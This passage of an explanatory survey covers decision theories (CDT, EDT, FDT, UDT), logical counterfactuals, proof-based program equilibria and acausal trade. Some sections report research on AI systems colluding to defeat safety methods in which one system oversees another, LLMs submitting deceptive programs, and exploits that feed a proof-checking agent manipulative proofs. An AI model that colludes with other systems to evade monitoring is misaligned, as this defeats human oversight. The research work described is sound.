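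| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT | Average gain from a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | +$979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | +$4,950 |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | −$900 |

The tickle defence does not rescue EDT from XOR blackmail, because the agent pays even if she knows everything about her own motives. XOR blackmail is therefore a better case against EDT than the smoking lesion. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT leads people to manage the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since other theories, including FDT, also favor one-boxing.

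### Whether FDT agents really do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the ground that FDT agents get more of what they want. Lewis had objected that a predictor can always reward irrational people. They reply by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides to do it. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness is hard to define. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. FDT agents would always lose under this rule, even though it refers only to behavior.

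Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, an agent has a secret that would ruin her, and she can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is sure nothing similar will happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, since she has already been blackmailed and can't choose not to have been.

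Yudkowsky and Soares knowingly accept this result. In their version, exposure of the secret would cost the victim $1,000,000, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and there is a small chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. If that chance is 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even when she has received the letter by mistake. She would pay if the chance were above 0.1%.

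Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, so he turns to the claim about results. Among agents who face the same choice, those who follow CDT do better, because they pay the blackmailer and avoid ruin, or take both full boxes. FDT agents look better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation. He agrees that an engineer building an agent should count this, but says the engineer would still have no guarantee that FDT agents would do better, since someone might set out to punish them.

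Schwarz also thinks the engineer could more simply keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose the agent values her twin's points as much as her own. Cooperating then yields a total of 2 instead of 1 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects, so a CDT agent cooperates. Similarly, an agent with enough pride will refuse to pay blackmailers. This is a real alternative for AI design, but it is not equivalent to FDT, because the caring agent also gives up a point to a twin who is certain to defect, which an FDT agent would not do. Schwarz's agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. He considers this harmless because such situations almost never arise, though that is easier to believe of people than of software.

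Another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, concerns what FDT agents hold fixed. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if each generation's choice must match the last, because then nobody can explain why the first father had children. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that a match was likely, and that he saw no sense in which FDT agents do better here, even on average. Whether they do better on average depends largely on who is counted. An average over only people who exist leaves out those who would not have been born under a policy of childlessness, and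 their existence is the benefit the FDT agent counts.

### The bomb

The case that critics now cite most comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it expected her to take Right, and she can see the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice will never affect anyone else.

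An FDT agent takes Left because, if her decision procedure output Left, the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb and no fee. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, defended the verdict in comments on the critique. He judges a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. An agent disposed to take Right nearly always pays $100, while one disposed to take Left nearly always pays nothing and burns only if the predictor errs. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares an agent who complains once she sees the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at very good odds, lost, and now calls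 the bet irrational. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents get into it, because that determines the odds.

MacAskill had anticipated the appeal to prior probabilities. He argued that an agent who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that she prefers hummus, should not order avocado just because it looked better at the start. Demski replied that the best policy, judged from the start, is to order whichever one she turns out to like. UDT agents use what they learn, and depart from ordinary updating only where someone's prediction of their response has already affected what happens, as in the bomb case.

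Another commenter noticed that MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. The real agent, seeing a bomb, would then know that the predictor had erred, and even a UDT agent would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) therefore specifies that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. But then an agent who sees a bomb can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should still take Right, since she loses nothing by it if she is simulated and survives if she is real. A UDT agent takes Left because she cares what happens to the real person, whether or not she is that person. The commenter thought this acceptable in an AI, which needs no selfish values, but a real difficulty for a theory about humans.

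The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) offers a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. He argues that FDT's defenders confuse which dispositions are useful to have with which acts are rational, and that decision theory is about acts, not about how to program an AI.

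MacAskill draws the same distinction but wants to answer both questions with CDT. A CDT supporter can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because other people often notice what sort of person one is. As for what to code into an AI, MacAskill expects the answer to be much messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power. Demski responds that CDT and EDT agents would install FDT if they could choose how to handle many of these future problems, while FDT agents would keep FDT.

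The bomb objection is therefore weaker than it first appears for people who build machines, because they choose the machine's disposition in advance. But a machine that follows FDT will still take the box with the bomb if the unlikely case occurs, so its designers have to be confident that the odds in its model of the world are right.

### Which systems run the same algorithm?

FDT's advice depends on which things in the world share the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not share it. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where someone is from. This resembles Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories. An FDT agent would presumably treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing was part of the reason for wanting FDT. Demski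 is willing to accept two-boxing in such cases, but he also suggests that some dependence may remain. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they heard as children, imagining that one of them chooses differently may mean imagining that the others do too.

MacAskill also objects that the boundary is arbitrary. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also, through some blind process, puts money in the box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that somebody reads the gene, predicts the agent's choice from it, and fills the box accordingly. As this reader becomes more sophisticated, FDT must at some point switch to recommending one box. Demski answers that any theory of expected value has such tipping points, since a tiny change in the numbers can make a different act best. This is a fair reply about sudden changes in advice, but it doesn't settle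 where the line between a gene and a predictor lies.

A deeper problem is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. It might compute the negative of each answer, or it might run the same algorithm as the ordinary calculator, in a country where the minus sign means "positive". He sees nothing in the machines themselves that settles which. A looser standard for what counts as the same algorithm makes the problem worse, because unrelated processes may then count as running the agent's algorithm. If some part of the US economy happened to match it, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

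Demski concedes that this is a serious obstacle and that a good account must not bring in the economy. But he thinks others need such an account too, including anyone who believes that whether a creature suffers depends on the computations in its brain. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog points to the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal for deciding which computations a physical system implements, and thinks the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

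The difficulty is small for two runs of one program on the same input, and much larger for near copies. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether Claude Opus 4.6, when it imagines a different output from its own algorithm, should also imagine a different output from Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 could treat its own output as ordinary evidence of what Opus 4.7 will do, but this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. The smoking lesion then becomes a problem again, because learning that one's algorithm favors smoking is evidence of the lesion.

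Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives almost no advice, and believes that no academic decision theorist accepts it, not even Levinstein. A published decision theorist replied in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), offering to be counted as an exception. The reply admits that FDT has definitional problems but proposes building well-defined variants that achieve what FDT attempted. It also argues that once predictors respond to what an agent *would* do, decision theory begins to merge with game theory, which is why a good strategy can look irrational in an unlucky branch.

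### Dai's doubts and the problem of equally good policies

Dai himself has become less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he writes that he is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this work as the discovery of new puzzles rather than as a clear advance.

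One of Dai's puzzles is that indexical values, such as caring about *my* welfare in particular, are unstable under copying. A selfish agent who is about to be copied wants both future copies to do well, so she wants each to give up $1 whenever this gets the other $2. After the copying, each copy wants to keep her dollar. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, but humans seem to have them. Dai also asks how humans are supposed to reason about correlations with other agents, since they can't read their own source code as the AI in his 2009 post could.

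*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the LessWrong user loops (November 2026), shows that even ideal copies sometimes need a way to act differently from one another, which functional decision theory does not supply. In the puzzle, 1,000 identical agents cannot communicate and have no source of randomness. Each can volunteer at a cost of $1. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. Since the agents all do the same thing, either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets $0, so no reasonable theory recommends volunteering.

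If the agents have serial numbers from 1 to 1,000, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. The post's author believes that FDT agents who choose single acts won't either, because they treat agents with different numbers as deciding independently. Dai fixed this flaw with UDT1.1. FDT agents who choose policies can do far better. Under the policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", an agent who doesn't yet know her number can expect about $999,000.

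But "only number 2 volunteers" is exactly as good, and so are 998 other policies. Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for choosing among them. Identical agents need no rule, because their shared program will break the tie the same way in all of them, so they will settle on the same volunteer. If their programs differ slightly, agent 1 may conclude that agent 2 should volunteer while agent 2 concludes that agent 1 should, and then nobody volunteers.

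A commenter asked whether a good theory should let agents randomize instead. Each agent could then volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, for an average payoff of roughly $992,000. That is slightly less than a perfectly shared tie-break would earn, but the agents would not need to pick the same volunteer. AI systems from different developers might all follow FDT and still break ties differently, so randomizing would be more useful to them than to exact copies.

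## Since 2010: reasoning about actions one will not take

A deterministic program gives exactly one output for a given input. If an agent is such a program and its code leads it to take a $5 bill, then it is logically impossible for it to take the $10 bill instead, even before anyone runs the code. Yet an agent following functional decision theory compares what would follow from each candidate output, including the ones its program never gives. Claims about what would hold if a fixed computation gave a different output are called logical counterfactuals.

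In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. So for an agent that takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" are both true. From about 2010, people who tried to write UDT as a program that proves things about itself found that this can cause problems, even though an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know which of its options is impossible.

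### Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems one by one. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can also express claims about what a program outputs and what PA itself proves.

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) will accept, for every P, that if PA proves P, then P is true. But Löb's theorem shows that if PA proves this claim for some P, then PA also proves P itself. So if PA could prove that "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. This yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency.

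The theorem matters for agents because a programmer can easily make "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" hold. The programmer only has to write a program that takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will take that action.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows both its own code and its surroundings. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with. The agent looks for a proof of what each action yields and then takes the action with the higher yield. It ought to prove that A = 5 gives U = 5 and that A = 10 gives U = 10. But consider the following statement S, which *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* writes out:

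(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The arrow means only that the first part is not true while the second is false. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S and the agent finds it.
2. According to S, $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes $5.
3. The first half of S is now true because the agent has $5. The second half is true because the agent did not take $10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.
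5. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Everything the agent believed is true, but S is true only because the agent acted on it. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", and points out that such a proof is no reason to take the $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the second step assumes an agent built to look for S specifically. Such an agent could never take $10, so its failure is little evidence about agents that try to maximize their money. The objection is right about the simplest version. An agent that considers every statement of this form may find the correct one first and take $10, in which case S is false and a sound theory doesn't prove it. But the outcome then depends on the order of the search, and in a complicated environment the correct proof is not guaranteed to come first.

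*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem and shows how someone could exploit it. Its agent accepts a proof from outside, checks that the proof is valid, and acts on it if it shows that some action is best. A malicious supplier can manipulate the agent, even though the agent checks the proof, by supplying a valid one that leads it to the worse action.

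### Repairs and their costs

One repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the agent's theory is consistent, the search therefore can't find such a proof, because the agent would refute it by taking the action. This blocks the route to S, which depends on the agent becoming sure that it won't take the $10. The drawback is that the agent can never prove in advance what it will choose, even when doing so would be harmless. If its theory contains an error, the agent may also prove that it won't take some terrible action, and then take it for that reason.

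*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes another repair, in which the agent considers how a similar agent would act. The agent can suppose without contradiction that a different program takes the $10. But this method requires deciding where in the world to substitute that program. If a predictor has a rewritten version of the agent's code that always gives the same answers, replacing only the agent leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method gives the same advice as CDT. Replacing every equivalent program requires a way to recognize them all.

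*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) is a parable that defends leaving the planner out of the simulation. Delivery robots in the asteroid belt choose a route by simulating only the launch and flight of the pizza. One robot, sued for taking a slow route, insists that only a simulation of the whole station is realistic. No faster route can occur in that simulation, because it includes the robot's own program, which never selects one. Other robots have tried to plan with the full simulation, but their simulated selves start further simulations until the memory runs out.

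This is a good account of how people and machines ordinarily plan. In Newcomb's problem, though, a simulation that omits the planner also omits the link between the planner's reasoning and the prediction. FDT needs a comprehensive simulation that is still useful for making plans, and the parable ends with the question of whether one is possible.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

An agent could also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires the agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

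The method uses an imaginary market with a contract for every mathematical claim. Each contract pays $1 if its claim is true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are programs that can compute their trades efficiently. A logical inductor sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If prices kept going wrong in a way that an efficient program could notice, that program could make such profits. The price of a contract on the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7 therefore settles near 10 cents long before anyone computes the digit, provided that such digits look random to every efficient program.

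An agent can use these prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each action. While it is unsure what it will do, neither condition is contradictory. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that recreates the five-and-ten problem. The trader spends its wealth betting that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, and makes accurate bets about the $5. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. Because the bets about the $10 were conditional on the agent taking it, the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. Other traders may have more accurate beliefs but too little wealth to correct the price.

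One attempted fix is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability, so that the false bets eventually lose money. The agent will then occasionally do things it has good reason to think disastrous. Exploration also shows it what happens when it acts at random, which can differ from what happens when it acts deliberately. Suppose a Newcomb predictor can foresee the agent's decisions but not its random draws. If the agent normally takes both boxes, it will find nothing when it takes one at random. If it normally takes one box, it will find $1,001,000 when it takes both at random. In either case, it learns to take both boxes.

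Logical induction also leaves open how an agent could be updateless about mathematics. In a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that pays would have to give weight to a world where the digit is different, even after computing the actual one. An exchange in the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* raises the difficulty that ignoring ordinary observations fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but it is unclear what view of reality would fit ignoring mathematical facts.

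### The same theorem makes copies cooperate

The self-fulfilling proofs that lead the five-and-ten agent to choose badly can also be useful. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

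Tennenholtz's example program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the earlier twin prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots get 1 point each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 0, so cooperation is stable. This requires no acausal reasoning, because each player's choice of program causally affects what the other program does.

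CliqueBot is fragile, however. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such a program defects against a copy of itself if someone adds an irrelevant comment to the copy's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, presents a more robust program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

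Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require proving that the other can prove it, and so on forever. The theorem avoids this regress. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. This implication is provable in PA from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation in symbols.

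One can also show the result without assuming Löb's theorem. Logicians can write a sentence L equivalent to "if there is a proof of L, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can also prove that L has a proof.
2. From L and the fact that L has a proof, PA derives that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
3. FairBot finds this derivation and cooperates.
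4. So if there is a proof of L, FairBot cooperates with itself. This is exactly what L claims, and PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since there is a proof of L, FairBot cooperates, by the same three steps.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and with some that use a different formal theory. As long as PA proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A player facing FairBot therefore can't earn more than 1 point, and two FairBots are in equilibrium.

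But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the extra point it would get by defecting. Bárász and colleagues thought this a serious flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in PA+1, which is PA with that assumption added.

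The table shows the points that the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| PrudentBot | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander considers PrudentBot's form odd and dislikes the rule of defecting whenever a search finds no reason to cooperate. A follow-up, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, notes that programs of this kind would cooperate with anyone if PA were inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The proposed alternative searches for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. One such program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot,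 but it doesn't exploit CooperateBot, and it runs forever if it finds neither kind of reason.

### From ideal provers to language models

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots limited in this way still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but checking every proof up to that length takes exponential time. *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (cousin_it, 2026) replaces the search with programs that write down the proof they need, which takes only polynomial time. The key idea came from a free version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

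In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, but here each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 1%, the chain runs to about 100 levels on average. The last level always cooperates, and every level above it copies that move. An opponent that always defects gets 2 points in 1% of games and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.02, whereas cooperating earns it 1.

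Players can cooperate even if they choose different designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. It also discusses CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The same kind of conditional misled the five-and-ten agent, but it causes no problem here, because a proof that CIMCIC will defect would make the conditional provable and so lead CIMCIC to cooperate.

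Language models can now write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), leading models predicted what programs would do and submitted their own programs to repeated games, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs maximized their payoff, while others were cooperative or deceptive. The code a player reads in these games is the code that runs, so a program can deceive a player only if the player misunderstands its code. FairBot is immune to this because it cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, but a language model that judges code by reading it can misjudge what the code will do.

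Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to criticize or oversee another, so two systems that cooperate could defeat the method. Their model covers agents that know only a little about each other, for instance that they come from the same company. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. They checked their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium, and the more of it emerged when successful programs spread through a population. The experiments suggest that developers could reduce collusion by limiting what AI systems can find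 out about each other, though they used simple programs, not language models.

### Taylor's argument against FDT

FairBot never supposes anything false, because it only checks what its opponent does, whereas an FDT agent has to suppose that its own program gives outputs it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general method for this, but in one passage called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher writing as jessicata (2026), disagrees. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, she argues that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so FDT is ill-defined. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, but none of them can do it.

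Taylor starts from a consistent theory, such as PA, that proves every true statement of the form "this program, run on this input, halts and returns this result". She defines a computational logical counterfactual as, roughly, a false supposition about a program's behavior, such as that it returns 1 when it actually returns 0. An FDT agent needs such a supposition for every option except the one it takes. But the theory already proves what the program returns, so adding the supposition produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

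The calculator example from the FDT paper shows how hard it is to change one arithmetic fact without affecting others. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. The ordinary rules of arithmetic still give 7336, so 7336 = 7337, and subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Avoiding this contradiction means giving up some of the rules, and the rules of arithmetic don't determine which. One could keep 6288 + 1049 = 7337, or change it to 7338 so that adding one more still makes the sum one larger. An FDT agent's decision may depend on such choices, since they determine which other systems would have behaved differently.

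Taylor believes the problem is ill-posed, but she thinks its being difficult or impossible would also be enough for her case against FDT. Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT, conceded part of this in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they wrote that every formulation of the theory they knew of needs logical counterfactuals with impossible premises and a notion of similarity between decision procedures.

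Several writers had tried to fill the gap before Taylor's post. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define what it means to intervene on a logical fact, using Parfit's hitchhiker as an example. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead sets logical counterfactuals aside. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* acknowledges that FDT has no axiomatic system yet. It suggests that one might be possible if the system strictly separated the agent's alternative models from the actual mathematics, and if FDT needs only a limited range of suppositions. Such a system would answer Taylor, but *Contaminated Worlds Theory* describes the idea as speculative.

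Another approach treats logical counterfactuals as claims about what the agent knows. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B, and get 10 points each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. A player may learn that the other will make the same choice, or learn that the other will choose A. Choosing A is best in both cases, but when the player considers B, they imagine the other player switching too in the first case and staying with A in the second, even though the physical situation could be identical. Treating counterfactuals this way avoids contradiction, because an agent can be uncertain about a fixed fact. But a counterfactual that depends only on what the agent knows is close to a conditional probability, so this approach moves FDT towards EDT.

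Mathematicians also reason sensibly from impossible premises. They say that if a program could decide whether any given program halts, another could decide whether any given logical formula is valid, and they don't regard this as trivially true. But computability theory gives such claims an exact meaning in terms of what an ordinary program could do with access to a device that reports whether any given program halts. FDT has no comparable definition for supposing that a program had a different output.

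Defenders can reply that CDT has trouble with counterfactuals too. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an agent could have chosen differently only if the laws had been broken or the universe had begun differently. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains that standard theories have to accept one of these unattractive results, which causes problems for CDT, and proposes a theory that avoids both. Soares makes a related point in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Critics accuse FDT agents of not choosing the best response to their beliefs, but the best response depends on which counterfactuals one uses. If traveling to Aleppo costs something, staying in Damascus is the best response by FDT's standard.

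This reply shows that causalists also have a problem to solve, but theirs is less serious, because a universe with a different beginning can be described without contradiction and one in which 6288 + 1048 = 7337 cannot. Taylor's objection therefore stands until someone offers a rule for choosing which mathematical truths to suspend.

### Which theories the objection reaches

Taylor aims her argument only at FDT's published formula and excludes TDT, UDT and a form of EDT that conditions on mathematical facts. Whether UDT avoids FDT's problem depends on what it means, in McAllister's formula, to suppose that the agent implements a certain policy. UDT has the same problem if this means supposing that a known program behaves differently, but not if it means conditioning on a fact about which the agent is still uncertain.

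| Approach | What the agent considers | Must it suppose a contradiction? | Main remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | Its program giving each possible output | Yes | Which mathematical facts to change |
| EDT | Each act as a piece of evidence | No, while it is unsure what it will do | Acts it is certain it will not take |
| CDT | Each act as a change in the physical world | No | What else to change if the laws are deterministic |
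| FairBot, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program | What the opponent actually does | No | Getting and analyzing the opponent's code |

EDT's remaining difficulty is that conditioning on an act requires dividing by the act's probability. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, this probability is zero, and EDT can't define what would follow from taking it. If the probability is merely tiny, the estimate may rest on bets that are never settled. An EDT agent doesn't have to revise arithmetic, but it does have to remain somewhat uncertain about its own choice.

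Taylor had earlier proposed ways to do without logical counterfactuals. In one of the schemes in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an agent that imagines acting differently imagines that it has different source code. This is consistent because which program a machine runs is an ordinary fact about the world. Similarly, a player choosing between FairBot and DefectBot for one of Tennenholtz's games is comparing two programs that each have their own fixed output. A developer deciding what kind of agent to build can also ask how different programs would fare against predictors and copies, without supposing that any of them returns an output other than the one its code determines.

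## Since 2017: bargains with agents who cannot be contacted

FairBot can cooperate only after reading its opponent's code. Some writers believe that agents can cooperate without any contact, even if they are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each would have to work out what the other is likely to do. People have used this idea to argue that a hostile AI might spare humanity, and that developers should be careful about which decision theory their systems learn.

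### Acausal trade, step by step

In acausal trade, each side does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same in return. Critch (2023), in *acausal normalcy*, retells the usual story before criticizing it. Civilization A cares about animal welfare, civilization B wants beautiful paperclips, and neither can reach the other. The trade might go like this:

1. A works out that a civilization like B probably exists, and simulates it.
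2. The simulated B is itself simulating A, to find out what A will do.
3. A learns that B will give some animals happy lives if it finds that A makes paperclips, and not otherwise.
4. A makes some paperclips. B, which has learned the matching fact about A, looks after some animals.

Neither side can check on the other or punish it. If B would have looked after the animals anyway, or would never have done so, A gains nothing by making paperclips.

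In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps distant strangers because its own decision to help is evidence that agents who think as it does are helping too. This doesn't require any agent to simulate another.

### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set out the case for ECL under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality. It has three main premises:

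- The universe, or a multiverse, is large enough to contain a great many agents we will never meet.
- Some of them think about decisions like this one much as we do, although they want different things.
- A rational agent takes account of what its choice indicates about the choices of similar agents, as under EDT and most other acausal theories.

If we promote other agents' values when we can do so with little sacrifice, we should expect more of the agents who resemble us to do the same. Some of them will be able to promote ours. This works only if both sides care about what happens in places they can never visit.

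Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by her values, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who care about art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is already as interesting as she wants but still has wars and lonely people, and she could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little of what she values.

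Suppose first that these two are the only agents. Let δ be the amount by which the suffering reducer's decision to help raises the probability that the art lover helps. The suffering reducer gives up 1 unit by helping and gains an expected 100δ units, so helping is worthwhile for her if δ is above 1%. If each could provide only 2 units to the other instead of 100, δ would have to be above 50%.

In a large world, some distant agents share her values, which complicates her choice. Suppose there are a million suffering reducers and a million art lovers, all with the same choice. If she helps the art lovers, other suffering reducers probably do so too, and each one who does gives up 1 unit of what she wants. Because they think much as she does, suppose her choice raises their probability of helping by 50 percentage points. Her values then lose about 500,000 units. The net result depends on how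 closely the art lovers' choices follow hers.

| Rise in art lovers' probability of helping | Gain to her values | Loss to her values | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | +9,500,000 |
| 1 point | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | +500,000 |
| 0.5 points | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 points | 100,000 | 500,000 | −400,000 |

Making both populations a thousand times larger multiplies every total by a thousand but doesn't change the break-even point. So once the world is large, its exact size hardly matters. The important factor is how strongly an agent's choices correlate with those of agents who have different values, relative to those of agents who share its values.

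### What ECL would have agents do

In the simplest case, all the agents make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit b for its own values, or a benefit c for each of k others picked at random. If they all help, each can expect to receive k × c, so they should help if k × c is greater than b. Oesterheld points out that an agent who follows this rule gives its own values no priority.

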